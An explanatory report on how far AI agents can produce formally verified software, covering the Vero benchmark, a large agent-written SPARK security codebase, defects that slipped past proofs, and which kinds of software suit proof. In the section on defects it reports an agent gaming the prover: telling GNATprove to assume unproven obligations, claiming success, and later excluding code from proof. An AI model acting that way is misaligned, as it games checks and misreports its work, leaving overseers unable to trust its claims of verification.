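The Vero benchmark has 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The researchers translated the projects into Lean from Python and from languages made for verification. In the main test, an agent has 90 minutes per project to write every function and prove every specification. A project counts as complete only if every proof passes, because any gap could hide a bug.

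The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting in the Codex tool, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and Claude Sonnet 5 completed two. Ten of the projects were not completed by any agent, even in a version of the test that supplied the code.

The average project has 63 specifications. If each one had an independent 87.3% chance of success, almost no project would be complete. But 27 were complete, so the failures must cluster. For example, in piggybank, a program that holds digital money, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed the same six. The 17 each concern a single action, such as refusing a negative deposit, while the six concern properties that must hold after any series of actions, such as the recorded balance matching the money the program holds.

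To prove a claim of the second kind, an agent has to find a fact that stays true through every possible action, just as a loop invariant stays true through every pass. This often requires a chain of lemmas, or intermediate results. Ye, Lou and colleagues grouped specifications by the length of this chain in one agent's solutions and compared how often the other runs passed. When agents wrote both code and proof, specifications that needed no lemma passed 83.9% of the time, and those with a chain of four or more passed 50.6%.

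Referring to other modules added little difficulty by itself. Reasoning about repeated actions and about definitions supplied by the project caused the most difficulty. Size therefore matters mainly when it creates properties of the whole system rather than of one function. Theory raises the same concern about interactions for ordinary review, and here measurements show the effect.

The projects in Vero are also small for repositories. GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof. In a few cases, agents replaced a fast algorithm with a simpler and slower one because it was easier to prove. Breen and colleagues saw the effect of such choices on contest problems. Their system solved 127 easy and medium problems with a proof, but only 38 of those solutions also passed the contest's tests. The others gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, partly because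 the researchers had to translate them into Python.

Results on larger systems look better when agents get more help. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that the best agent in an earlier study solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from real Rust systems, but the study gave agents the relevant lemmas in advance, which they would have to find themselves in a real project.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days for the xv6 proof, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The proof work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The theorem restricts which outputs the system may produce but doesn't require any output, so a system that hung forever would satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out one program spying on another.

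### 77,700 lines of verified security software

The largest collection of verified code by AI agents in these studies comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write encryption routines, several secure-communication programs and a chat client in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada. The tool GNATprove turns SPARK code into proof obligations (*Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, 2025), which automatic solvers try to prove.

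The collection has 77,700 lines, of which people wrote 1,800 and agents the rest. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. That total is a poor measure of how much of the software is correct, because a proof can establish either functional correctness, meaning that the program computes the right answer, or only the absence of run-time errors, meaning that it never reads outside its memory, overflows a number or uses a value it never set. The shop's faulty page function never crashes, so a proof that it has no run-time errors wouldn't expose the bug.

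| Part of the collection | Lines | Obligations per 1,000 lines | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | 33,100 | about 1,050 | correct results for some routines, no run-time errors for the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | about 160 | no run-time errors, and correct reading of its input formats |
| Web encryption and chat client | 15,000 | about 230 | no run-time errors |
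| Private-network software (IKEv2) | 6,700 | about 300 | no run-time errors |
| Remote login (SSH) | 3,800 | about 310 | no run-time errors |
| Hash map (a lookup table), written by people | 1,800 | about 2,800 | correct results |

The hash map makes up 2% of the code but a tenth of the proof obligations, which suggests that full correctness requires proving much more. The newest encryption methods, designed to resist quantum computers, and all the communication programs have been proved only to be free of run-time errors.

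The estimate that this approach cuts human time by a factor of 20 to 40 comes from one comparison. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write the encryption method FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. With agents, Philipp spent about six hours on supervision, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time he spent reviewing the code and preparing instructions for the agents lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. An expert would probably have been faster than a junior developer, and neither version had a proof of functional correctness.

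There is reason to think the saving is real, though its size is uncertain. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) looked at ten programs that people verified by hand. The specifications and proofs were about 1.14 times as long as the code and tests, and the effort was hard to predict. Much of that effort went into writing hints for the checker, a task that agents now do.

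### Defects that passed every proof

Philipp reports several problems that remained after GNATprove had approved the code, or that an agent had hidden from it.

For FrodoKEM, the agent wrote a routine that packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. The code passed the proofs, which covered only run-time errors, and the official tests for the smallest version. The tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

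In the SSH program, the agent mixed up the order of two inputs when it calculated the encryption keys, yet every proof passed. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, which was written independently, the opening exchange worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have calculated the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's messages. A more demanding proof could have caught the mistake, but only if someone had copied the order of the inputs correctly from the published standard into the specification.

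A proof that a program computes the right answer doesn't rule out timing leaks, in which the program reveals a secret key by taking slightly longer for some keys than for others. Philipp measured timing with two test tools and made the agent fix any failure, but a leak that the tools didn't trigger could remain.

The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations for another encryption method, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp noticed and forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. He couldn't ban all exclusions, because code that communicates with the network needs them, so a human reviewer has to check which ones are legitimate.

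Two proof obligations were correct but too hard for the automatic solvers, and an agent proved them in Isabelle, a more powerful system. The solvers' failure was safe because the tool reported that it had no proof instead of approving the code. The ordinary compiler that turns SPARK into machine code could still introduce errors, a risk that CompCert is designed to remove for C programs.

These are the defects that someone noticed. Philipp reports no independent search for others, so the number that escaped both the proofs and the other checks is unknown.

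### Which software proofs can keep up with

Proof scales best when one specification can cover many changes. After translating CompCert, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make the compiler produce faster programs. In 24 hours of active work, the agent built 106 versions that passed the complete proof. Each had to satisfy the same theorem, which states that the compiled program behaves as the original C program allows. People didn't have to review each version for wrong output, so more versions would not have required more reading. Programs compiled by the best version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled by the original CompCert, though some of that difference may have existed before the agent started.

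Few kinds of software have a stable definition of correctness. Those that do include compilers, encryption, file formats, communication standards, and rewrites that must behave exactly like an older program. Someone still has to translate the prose of public standards into logic, and Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish that translation themselves.

Customers don't need to specify general properties. For example, a team can prove that any program written in a suitable language never reads outside its memory, and agents reduce the work enough that teams can consider doing this for far more code. But the benefit is limited, since most of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026 had other causes.

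Most business software falls outside both groups. Its rules are unwritten and change often, and many of its qualities can't be expressed in formal logic. Philipp found no way to prove that his chat client looked acceptable or felt smooth to use. Ma, Mikek and colleagues could specify 242 of 266 larger Python tasks, which suggests that most individual changes could have a specification. But they already knew the right answer to each task. On the smaller issues, a model working only from the request wrote an acceptable specification little more than half the time.

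None of these studies measured what share of AI-written code has a formal specification. The closest evidence is a rough GitHub search by Breen and colleagues, which found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files, or one Dafny file for every 3,300 in Python. The count leaves out other verification languages and doesn't show who wrote the code. Even if the other languages together had ten times as many files as Dafny, the total would be about a third of one percent of the Python count.

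In the earlier worked example, doubling the volume of changes also doubled the number of escaped defects. If defects are spread evenly, a team using proof alone would need to prove half of its changes free of defects to bring that number back to its original level. Proof can cover that much of a compiler or an encryption library, but the rest of the code that AI writes will depend on tests and review as long as so little of it has a specification.
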